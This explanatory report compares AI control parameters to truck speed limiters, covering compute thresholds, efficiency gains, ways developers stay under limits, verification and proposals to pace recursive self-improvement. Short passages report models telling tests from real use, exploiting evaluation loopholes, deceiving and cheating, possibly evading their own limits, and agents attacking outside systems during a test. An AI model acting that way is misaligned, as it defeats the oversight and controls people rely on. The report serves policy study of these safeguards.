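# Adjustable limits for AI systems: which control parameters could work like a speed limiter

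## What a speed limiter does and what an AI equivalent would need

An adjustable limit on an AI system restricts a quantity that a person can measure and set, such as the amount of computation used to build the system or the number of actions it may take in an hour. Such a quantity is called a control parameter. The obvious model is a truck's speed limiter, which keeps the truck's speed below a set value and so limits the damage it can do. Proposals for AI cover many different quantities, and it is far from clear that limiting any of them would limit damage in the same way.

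In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers asked the US government for help with a plan to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In their letter, they called for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to the signatories, those tools do not yet exist.

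### How the limiter in a truck works

A speed limiter runs a simple loop. A sensor reads the vehicle's speed, and a controller compares it with the set value and cuts the fuel feed to the engine when the speed reaches that value. Early steam engines used the same principle. Spinning weights swung outward as the engine sped up, and their movement reduced the flow of steam.

*Council Directive 92/6/EEC*, issued by the Council of the European Communities in 1992, made speed limiters compulsory on the heaviest trucks and on large buses, with ceilings of 90 and 100 km/h respectively. Its preamble explains that the strong engine a truck needs to climb hills can also push it, on level ground, to speeds that its brakes and tyres cannot handle. The directive required truck limiters to be set at 86 km/h to leave room for technical error.

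*Council Directive 92/24/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1992), a companion law that has since been repealed, described the test. A driver starts 10 km/h below the set speed, pushes the accelerator to the floor and holds it there for at least 30 seconds after the speed settles, while instruments record the speed to within 1%. The settled speed may exceed the set speed by up to 5% or 5 km/h, whichever is greater. The limiter restricts the engine but is not allowed to apply the ordinary brakes, so gravity can still carry a truck past its set speed on a long descent.

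### Why speed suits the role

Speed is a single number, and a vehicle can measure its own. The link between speed and harm is also unusually well understood. A moving vehicle has kinetic energy E = ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. A 1,500 kg car carries about 145 kilojoules at 50 km/h and about 580 kilojoules at 100 km/h.

Speed also makes crashes more likely, because a faster car travels farther during the second or so a driver needs to react. The International Transport Forum's *Speed and Crash Risk* (2018) describes the Power Model, a statistical rule in which a 1% rise in average speed brings about 2% more injury crashes and 4% more fatal ones. Under this rule, fatal crashes grow with roughly the fourth power of average speed, so a 10% cut in speed should prevent about a third of them (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The Forum compared the model with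 eleven cases from ten countries. The size of the effect varied considerably, but no case had fewer crashes at a higher average speed. The WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) gives the same 4% figure for fatal crash risk.

Only the energy formula gives a bound, meaning a value that harm cannot exceed while the stated assumptions hold. One of those assumptions concerns mass, because a speed limiter bounds crash energy only if something else limits the vehicle's weight. At 90 km/h, a loaded 40-tonne truck has 12.5 megajoules of kinetic energy, about 27 times as much as the 1,500 kg car at the same speed.

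The limit can also be too high to prevent serious harm. According to the International Transport Forum, most pedestrians survive being hit at up to 30 km/h, but their risk of death is almost five times higher at 50 km/h than at 30. A truck limited to 90 km/h can still drive through a village fast enough to kill a pedestrian.

### Sealed limiters and limiters that a driver can override

The Council's technical directive required that nobody, including the driver, be able to raise or remove a heavy vehicle's set speed limit, even temporarily, while the vehicle was in use. Seals or special tools had to protect the limiter, and the applicant for approval had to analyse how a fault or tampering would affect it.

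For cars, by contrast, the UNECE's *Draft Supplement 1 to Regulation No. 89* (2002), a United Nations text, covers limiters that drivers set themselves. It requires that the driver can still exceed the chosen speed by a deliberate act, such as pressing the accelerator right down, and then receives a warning. The limiter switches off whenever the driver stops the engine.

Intelligent speed assistance, by contrast, is on by default. This newer system works out the local limit from road signs, roadside signals or digital maps. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), a driver may turn it off, but it comes back on at the next start. It also adapts to the speed limit on a village street, which a fixed limiter cannot do.

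A limit that the driver can override guards against inattention but does little to stop a driver who wants to go faster. Lawmakers turned to seals to stop those drivers. AI limits involve the same choice, because a limit that helps a careful company avoid accidents may do nothing to stop a reckless one.

### The parts of an AI system that a limit could act on

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm sets the parameters by adjusting them so that the model makes fewer mistakes. For a large general-purpose model, the main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey to which more than 100 experts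 contributed.

The unit for this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, about 53,000 of these chips would need a week to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

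A trained model needs further computation each time someone uses it. This is run-time compute, also called inference compute. Language models read and write tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word, and the context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates the cost of a request with a simple formula:

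run-time FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The formula includes a factor of two because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. "Active" parameters are those the model uses for a given token. An average request in late 2025 had about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of response, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to process it, or about four seconds of one A100 at full speed. The formula underestimates the compute for very long texts, because relating the tokens to one another then takes a growing share of the work.

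Small requests add up to a lot of compute. The same paper estimates that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, handles about 2 trillion tokens a day. On a generous assumption about model size, that takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP a day, which would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 25 days. A limit on training compute doesn't cover this run-time compute, which also affects what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come partly from letting models work for longer and write out intermediate steps before they answer.

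A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To act, it needs tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and scaffolding, the software that connects the model to those tools, gives it memory and runs it in a loop. The model, tools and scaffolding together make up an agent. The model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there, often for many steps. Every action passes through the scaffolding, so the scaffolding is a natural place for a limit.

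Limits can therefore act on building a model, on running it, or on what it may do once it runs:

| Control parameter | What it restricts | Unit or form | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Building | Total FLOP | Scalar |
| Pace of development | Building | Capability gained per month, or a waiting time | Scalar, but capability has no agreed unit |
| Run-time compute and sampling | Running | Tokens or attempts per task | Scalar |
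| Chip speed | Running, and building on the same chips | FLOP per second | Scalar |
| Context and data flow | Running and acting | Tokens held, bytes sent out | Scalar |
| Tool permissions | Acting | List of allowed tools and targets | Set |
| Action rate | Acting | Actions per minute | Scalar |
| Autonomy level | Acting | Step on a defined scale | Ordered steps |

A scalar is a quantity that a single number can describe, such as speed. FLOP and actions per minute are also scalars, so a regulator can halve a limit on either one or change it by any other amount. Autonomy levels, which describe how far an agent is designed to work without a person's involvement, are only ranked, so level 4 allows more independence than level 3, but the scale doesn't define how much more.

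Permissions are even harder to treat as a dial. An agent that may read and send email has more freedom than one that may only read it, because the larger set of permissions contains the smaller. But an agent that may only read email and one that may only run code cannot be ranked this way, because neither set contains the other. Counting permissions does not help either, since one dangerous permission can outweigh ten harmless ones. Ten separate permissions already make 1,024 possible combinations, and whoever sets the limit has to choose among them by judgement, which a slider cannot replace.

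### Thresholds, caps and throttles

People use "limit" to mean three things. A threshold is a value that triggers duties when someone crosses it. For example, a company may lawfully exceed the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold if it then does the required testing and reporting. A cap is a value that nobody may exceed. A throttle is a mechanism that lowers a quantity while the system is running. The sealed truck limiter uses a throttle to enforce a cap, whereas speed assistance that only sounds a warning works as a threshold.

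Any exact limit can be disputed. In its comments on a draft California report, LawAI, a legal research institute, concedes that setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but still considers thresholds useful and necessary. Speed limits are arbitrary only within a narrow range, because researchers know roughly what impact a human body can survive. AI has no comparable agreed figures, and proposed limits can differ by several powers of ten.

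### Five tests for an AI parameter

An AI equivalent would need to limit something that people can measure. One sensor can measure speed, and an inspector can check the reading with another. Heim and Koessler similarly value training compute because developers can estimate it before training starts, and the companies that supply the computing power can verify it without seeing the details of the model. Capability is harder to measure because it takes many tests, and a model may do better once someone finds a better way to use it.

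Enforcing a limit takes more than measuring the quantity. The quantity must pass through a point, such as a truck's fuel line, that someone other than the limited party controls. For trucks, the Council's 1992 directive allowed only approved workshops to install the device. For AI, the possible control points include chips, data centres and scaffolding, but the company subject to the limit often owns all of them. It also matters whether the quantity can go down again. A truck can slow down and an agent can take fewer actions, but the computation used to train a model can't be undone, so a cap on training compute has to work before training ends.

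*Does capability rise and fall with the parameter?* Capability is what a system can do when it tries, as measured by tests. If the parameter can fall by half with no effect on capability, limiting it does little to reduce the dangers that come from skill, such as help with designing a weapon. If capability follows the parameter closely, a limit can reduce those dangers, but it also hinders useful work, much as a speed limiter makes a truck deliver later.

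A stricter test is whether holding the parameter down bounds harm. An agent that can spend no more than $100 cannot lose more than $100 of its owner's money, however clever or foolish it is. Few parameters give such a firm bound. Most are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something hard to measure. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute correlates with loss (a measure of the model's prediction error), loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each link is imperfect. Some abilities appear to jump as loss improves, and risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself. In the simplest statistical case the correlations multiply, so three links of 0.8 would leave a correlation of about 0.5 between compute and risk.

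*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts compute thresholds only as a first filter for closer scrutiny and rejects them as a way to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Mistakes are more tolerable in a filter because a closer examination follows, whereas no further check follows a cap, so a dangerous model just below it would be allowed.

*Who can evade it, and how easily?* Evasion means keeping the measured quantity within its limit while the risk still rises. A truck owner can fit larger wheels, which make the sensor read too low, or drive somewhere else. Transports Québec's *Requirement regarding speed limiters* says truckers may switch the device off where it is not required. AI developers can also move to another country, or find better algorithms that get the same capability from less computation. Heim and Koessler regard such algorithmic improvements as natural progress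 rather than circumvention. That distinction may matter for a threshold, but a cap on compute becomes less effective either way.

How hard a limit is to evade depends on who is trying. A user may be unable to change a limit that the developer can remove in a minute, and a limit on a company's servers has no effect on someone who downloads a model and runs it at home. The AI system itself might also evade the limit, a possibility lawmakers never had to consider for vehicles. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A limit that relies on such tests, or on software that an agent can alter, may therefore fail even when everyone involved wants it to work.

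## Limits on training compute

Lawmakers who wanted a numerical measure for regulating AI have mostly chosen training compute. The EU, California and New York each set a threshold in FLOP, and a developer whose model passes it takes on extra duties. A cap, which would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, exists only in proposals.

### Estimating the size of a training run

A developer can estimate training compute in advance from two planned numbers:

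C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. A forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, takes about 2N operations per token, the same as at run time. A backward pass, in which the training algorithm calculates how to change each parameter, takes about 4N.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

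6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 63% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer could use almost 24 trillion tokens before crossing it. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens is well over:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The larger model is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the formula with a more detailed count that includes the extra work of processing long texts. The detailed count is 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about 6% more than the formula gives.

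Another method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If a developer reports 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the formula and 1.2 × 10²⁵ from its hardware records, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10²⁵. The model then counts as just over the EU threshold, even though the formula's figure is below it. An error of this size would matter more under a cap, because it could determine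 whether a training run is legal.

### Scaling laws

Regulators expected compute to predict capability because of scaling laws, which are statistical regularities linking the size of a training run to how well the finished model predicts text. Researchers measure this with the loss, also called log-perplexity. To calculate it, they show the model part of a text, look up the probability it gave to the token that came next, and take the negative natural logarithm of that probability (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The loss is the average of these values over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39.

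In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

L ≈ 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The formula gives a loss of about 1.86 for the 70-billion-parameter model above and about 1.82 for the 405-billion-parameter model, so loss falls slowly, by about 2% for six times as much compute. These figures are only illustrative because the constants depend on DeepMind's data.

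Small falls in loss have nonetheless accompanied large gains in what models can do. But Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on a single one. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, therefore learns little about it from a FLOP total.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

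| Law | Value | Duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish transparency reports and report critical incidents within 15 days; developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
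| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the government, report how the company protects the model from theft, share the results of safety tests |

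The European threshold now carries penalties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Act lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP poses no systemic risk, and it lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose.

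The laws differ in which compute they count. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and generating synthetic data, which is training text produced by another model. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They argued that the scaling laws describe only this stage and that later stages usually added around 1% to the total. The second reason soon weakened. Erben and colleagues, with Heim as a co-author, cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on later stages.

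### Proposals for a cap

Some campaigners and researchers want to ban training runs above a certain size. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, proposed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the same year would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²².

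Aguirre's cap is 1,000 times higher than the treaty's. Llama 3.1 405B used about 4% of the compute that Aguirre would allow and 38 times as much as the treaty would. Even the 70-billion-parameter model in the first example would use six times the compute the treaty allows. Aguirre's cap leaves room for models larger than Llama. The treaty's cap is meant to leave a wide safety margin because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

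The draft treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training and gather advanced chips in monitored facilities, so a FLOP limit is evidently not expected to hold on its own.

Heim and Koessler are more cautious. They accept that regulators may require precautions because a model has crossed a compute threshold, but they want developers to be able to drop those precautions if tests show they are unnecessary. A ban on training a model doesn't allow this correction, because developers can't test a model they haven't trained.

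### The dispute over compute as a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly because of timing and cost. Capability evaluations and user counts give better information about risk, but they are available only once the model exists or is in use. Training with more compute also costs more, so a threshold mostly spares small companies and universities.

Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds. In the abstract (Cohere, 2024), Hooker pointed out that no deployed model met the criteria of the US executive order, so the order did little to address harm from existing systems and relied on a belief that larger models would bring new dangers. Hooker also argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes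 and combining them with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of the thresholds, which serve as a first filter and so don't have to measure risk accurately. This is a good answer for the laws in the table, but it doesn't help supporters of a cap, who need to know roughly how much compute makes a model dangerous.

California's June 2025 expert report on frontier AI policy took a middle position. It considered compute the most attractive threshold of those that track a model's cost, but advised lawmakers to combine it with other measures for most purposes. SB 53, which became law three months later, combines compute with revenue and requires a state department to review the definitions every year.

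More recent criticism concerns how developers now use compute. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team, argues that some kinds of training add far more capability per operation than others. For example, 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using only about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

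According to Epoch AI, compute for such reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at 10% of pre-training compute and these rates hold, it catches up in about seven months even if it takes five months to grow tenfold. Growth that fast has to slow once reasoning training uses a large share of a company's chips. But by then, a FLOP total covers a different mix of training from the one the scaling laws described.

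Epoch AI's other two objections are that laws often leave out compute spent on helper models, and that a finished product's abilities also depend on its tools and on how long it may work on each answer. Epoch AI does not call for abolishing the thresholds. It expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most compute, which is enough to make a threshold useful for deciding which developers to examine.

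Governments may also like compute thresholds for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* compares them to the standard weights and measures that states once imposed on trade. FLOP gives officials a common unit for measuring an industry that is otherwise hard for them to observe.

### How efficiency gains erode a fixed value

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han measured this trend in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (September 2026). They trained small models with different combinations of publicly available training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut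 it by a factor of 3.7.

The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a reasonable estimate of the total, which is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate, made in 2024 from 231 language models, was higher. They concluded that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year. The table shows how these rates would reduce the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today.

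| Years from now | FLOP needed at 1.9-fold a year | FLOP needed at 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.2 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²² |

A regulator would have to lower a cap by 47% a year at the slower rate, and by 65% a year at the faster one, to keep this capability out of reach. At the slower rate, the 70-billion-parameter run from the first example would be large enough to produce the capability within a year.

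Neither rate is certain to apply to the largest models. Patel and Han trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and they suspect that careful data selection helps large models less than small ones. But Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms bring little or no benefit in small runs and a large benefit in big ones. Small experiments could therefore overstate or understate the gains at the frontier.

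Regulators face pressure to raise the threshold. Training compute for leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and Erben and colleagues warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2026, more than the authorities could examine. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. This makes sense if the aim is to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models. But it would not catch every model that reaches a given level of danger, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling and can fall below the threshold.

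### What the recent fall in loss adds

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models after pre-training in November 2026. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards. The evaluation group METR then analysed the figures, which covered 13 models tested on unseen code from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means the probability that a typical model gave to the right next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

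Steady growth in compute can't explain this, because the scaling formula gives smaller and smaller falls in loss when compute grows by the same factor every year. Either OpenAI's training runs suddenly became much larger, or the company learned to get more from each operation.

In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This suggests that larger training runs and better methods both contributed to the improvement. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which OpenAI's version leaves out. Without it, outsiders cannot tell which contributed more. A compute threshold would have registered an improvement that came mainly from larger runs but missed one that came mainly from better methods.

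The way the curve was measured may partly explain its shape. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports concerns that the shape is an artefact and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens from one model to the next. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the pattern but notes that the test set was small.

The years before the acceleration are stronger evidence that the link between compute and capability can shift. According to Mowshowitz, loss barely differed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. Lorica (2026) gives a closer comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after pre-training, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's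 *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports that the growth rate of its capability index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models.

One advantage of limiting loss rather than FLOP is that better algorithms would bring a developer closer to the limit instead of giving it more room, because they lower the loss. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not account for reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concern, a limit would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Loss also depends on the test text and how a developer splits it into tokens, so figures from two companies may not be comparable, while FLOP totals are much easier to compare.

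### Ways to stay under the line

One way a developer can build a strong model with a low FLOP total is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI.

Whether distillation keeps a model under a compute threshold depends on whether the teacher's compute counts. Suppose a 405-billion-parameter teacher guides the training of the 70-billion-parameter student on all 15 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and running the teacher takes another 2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The student's training alone is below the EU threshold, but adding the teacher's compute brings the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it.

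For a distilled model, Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run the teacher model but not the compute used to train it. They would also exclude compute used to generate synthetic data that developers could reuse for other models, although the AI Act's preamble mentions synthetic data. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in 2025 instead covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, regardless of their FLOP total.

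Developers can also build on earlier models, either by expanding a small trained model into a larger one or by combining several models into a single system that sends each token to the most suitable component. For such combinations, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the component with the most training compute. Ten models of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would count as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not 9 × 10²⁵. The researchers concede that developers could hide compute this way, but they found no evidence that developers do, and they expect combined models to gain much less capability than the summed compute would suggest.

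*Fine-tuning* is a more practical route because it costs little and anyone with a copy of the model can do it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With gains of that size, the 70-billion-parameter model could perform like one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and still be below the EU threshold.

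The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore modify the model using more compute than the EU threshold without taking on a provider's duties.

Erben and colleagues also suggest excusing developers from tracking minor operations in detail if together they make up less than 20% of training compute. This would save paperwork, but reasoning training that doubles a test score may fall below that threshold. Their proposal would therefore let regulators demand figures for a particular technique when they see a risk.

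A limit on training compute has other gaps because it assumes a single training run. Under the study's counting rules, failed experiments don't count towards the final model's total, even if the developer learned from them how to train it with less compute. Some developers may also move to continuous training, which has no clear end at which to add up the total. A finished model can also gain ability without further training if it gets more compute at run time.

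### Checking declared and hidden runs

A regulator can check the compute declared for a training run by comparing independent estimates. Erben and colleagues would ask for both the parameter-based and the hardware-based estimate and compare them with the energy used in training. The two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when the developer reports honestly, so only a large gap, such as a factor of ten, would suggest false reporting. A developer that invents a consistent set of numbers could still pass. Detecting this would require access to the hardware or to records that the developer does not control.

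Cloud companies have records of how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected, which is enough to calculate the most compute the customer could have used. This method works poorly when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. A customer could also divide a training run among several providers so that each sees only part of it. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and their owners may have no duty to answer the EU's questions.

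Finding undeclared runs requires finding the computers first. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies verify the identity of large customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and that regulators keep a map of large computing clusters. The revoked US order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size reaches the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. A cluster a tenth that size, which companies would not have had to report under the order, reaches it in about 29 days.

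Regulators could also check whether the finished model performs much better than its declared compute would suggest. However, an unusually efficient developer would look the same as a dishonest one. Erben and colleagues therefore also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, since employees at the developer or the cloud company may know about an unreported training run.

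## Limits on how fast AI capabilities advance

A cap on training compute limits how large a training run may be. Other proposals would slow developers down without limiting how capable AI eventually becomes. Supporters call this pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when developers in a country, or in the whole world, build AIs above a given level of capability.

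*Pacing the Frontier*, the AI workers' letter of July 2026, did not specify a pace. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a collection of reactions to the letter, Daniel Eth compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off. Another commenter had no idea how anyone would pace AI development or measure its speed.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) opposes a pause because developers might have to resume later from a worse position. Pacing would let a government speed development up or slow it down, depending on how well institutions are coping. Leicht also distinguishes pacing from safety legislation, because a government could slow AI down just to give legislators and network defenders time to catch up, without prescribing any safety measures.

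### How models speed up work on their successors

To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write the code, run an experiment and judge the result. In the next training run, they combine the changes that worked. A model can help with all of these steps, and a better model can help more, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

Suppose a company's next model would take 12 months of unaided research. If its current model doubles the speed of research, the company finishes in six months. If the new model triples the unaided speed, the next 12 months' worth of research takes four. The interval between models has shrunk by a third, even though the company hasn't hired anyone or bought any chips.

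There is evidence that such a loop has begun. METR published findings in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The economics blog Noahpinion describes an AI safety research project in which models had to propose and test their own hypotheses. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. That was a single project with only two people for comparison, so it is much weaker evidence than a measured change in a company's overall progress.

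In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing AI progress. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test, and Amodei feared that a more capable group could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

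Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those failures directly. He argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The delay each proposal would provide can be compared with that figure.

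### A waiting period before a new model may help build the next

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The legislation would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI) and create a power to block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

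The speed limit is a waiting period, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere between harmless uses of AI in development, such as writing code to filter data, and a model building its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Models cannot yet build their successors this way, but Amodei thinks they may soon.

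Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. During those days, the company can still use the new model for safety and security work, and it can continue capabilities research with its older models.

Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's defence of the shorter waiting period. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting to improve the next one, and gives human researchers more time to study the new model first. He compares the delay to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

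A waiting period resembles a speed limiter in that it caps how many generations of models, each helping to build the next, can be produced in a year. The cap is about six with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait. But a waiting period does not limit how much better each model is than the last, so it does not limit the yearly gain in capability.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy it. No safety or security incident caused the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work,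 and dozens moved earlier.

### How much time a wait would buy

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait per model generation absurdly short. He assumes that six more generations separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer control its AI, and that all progress stops during each wait. Anthropic would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström considers both assumptions generous and thinks the company should stop building such systems altogether.

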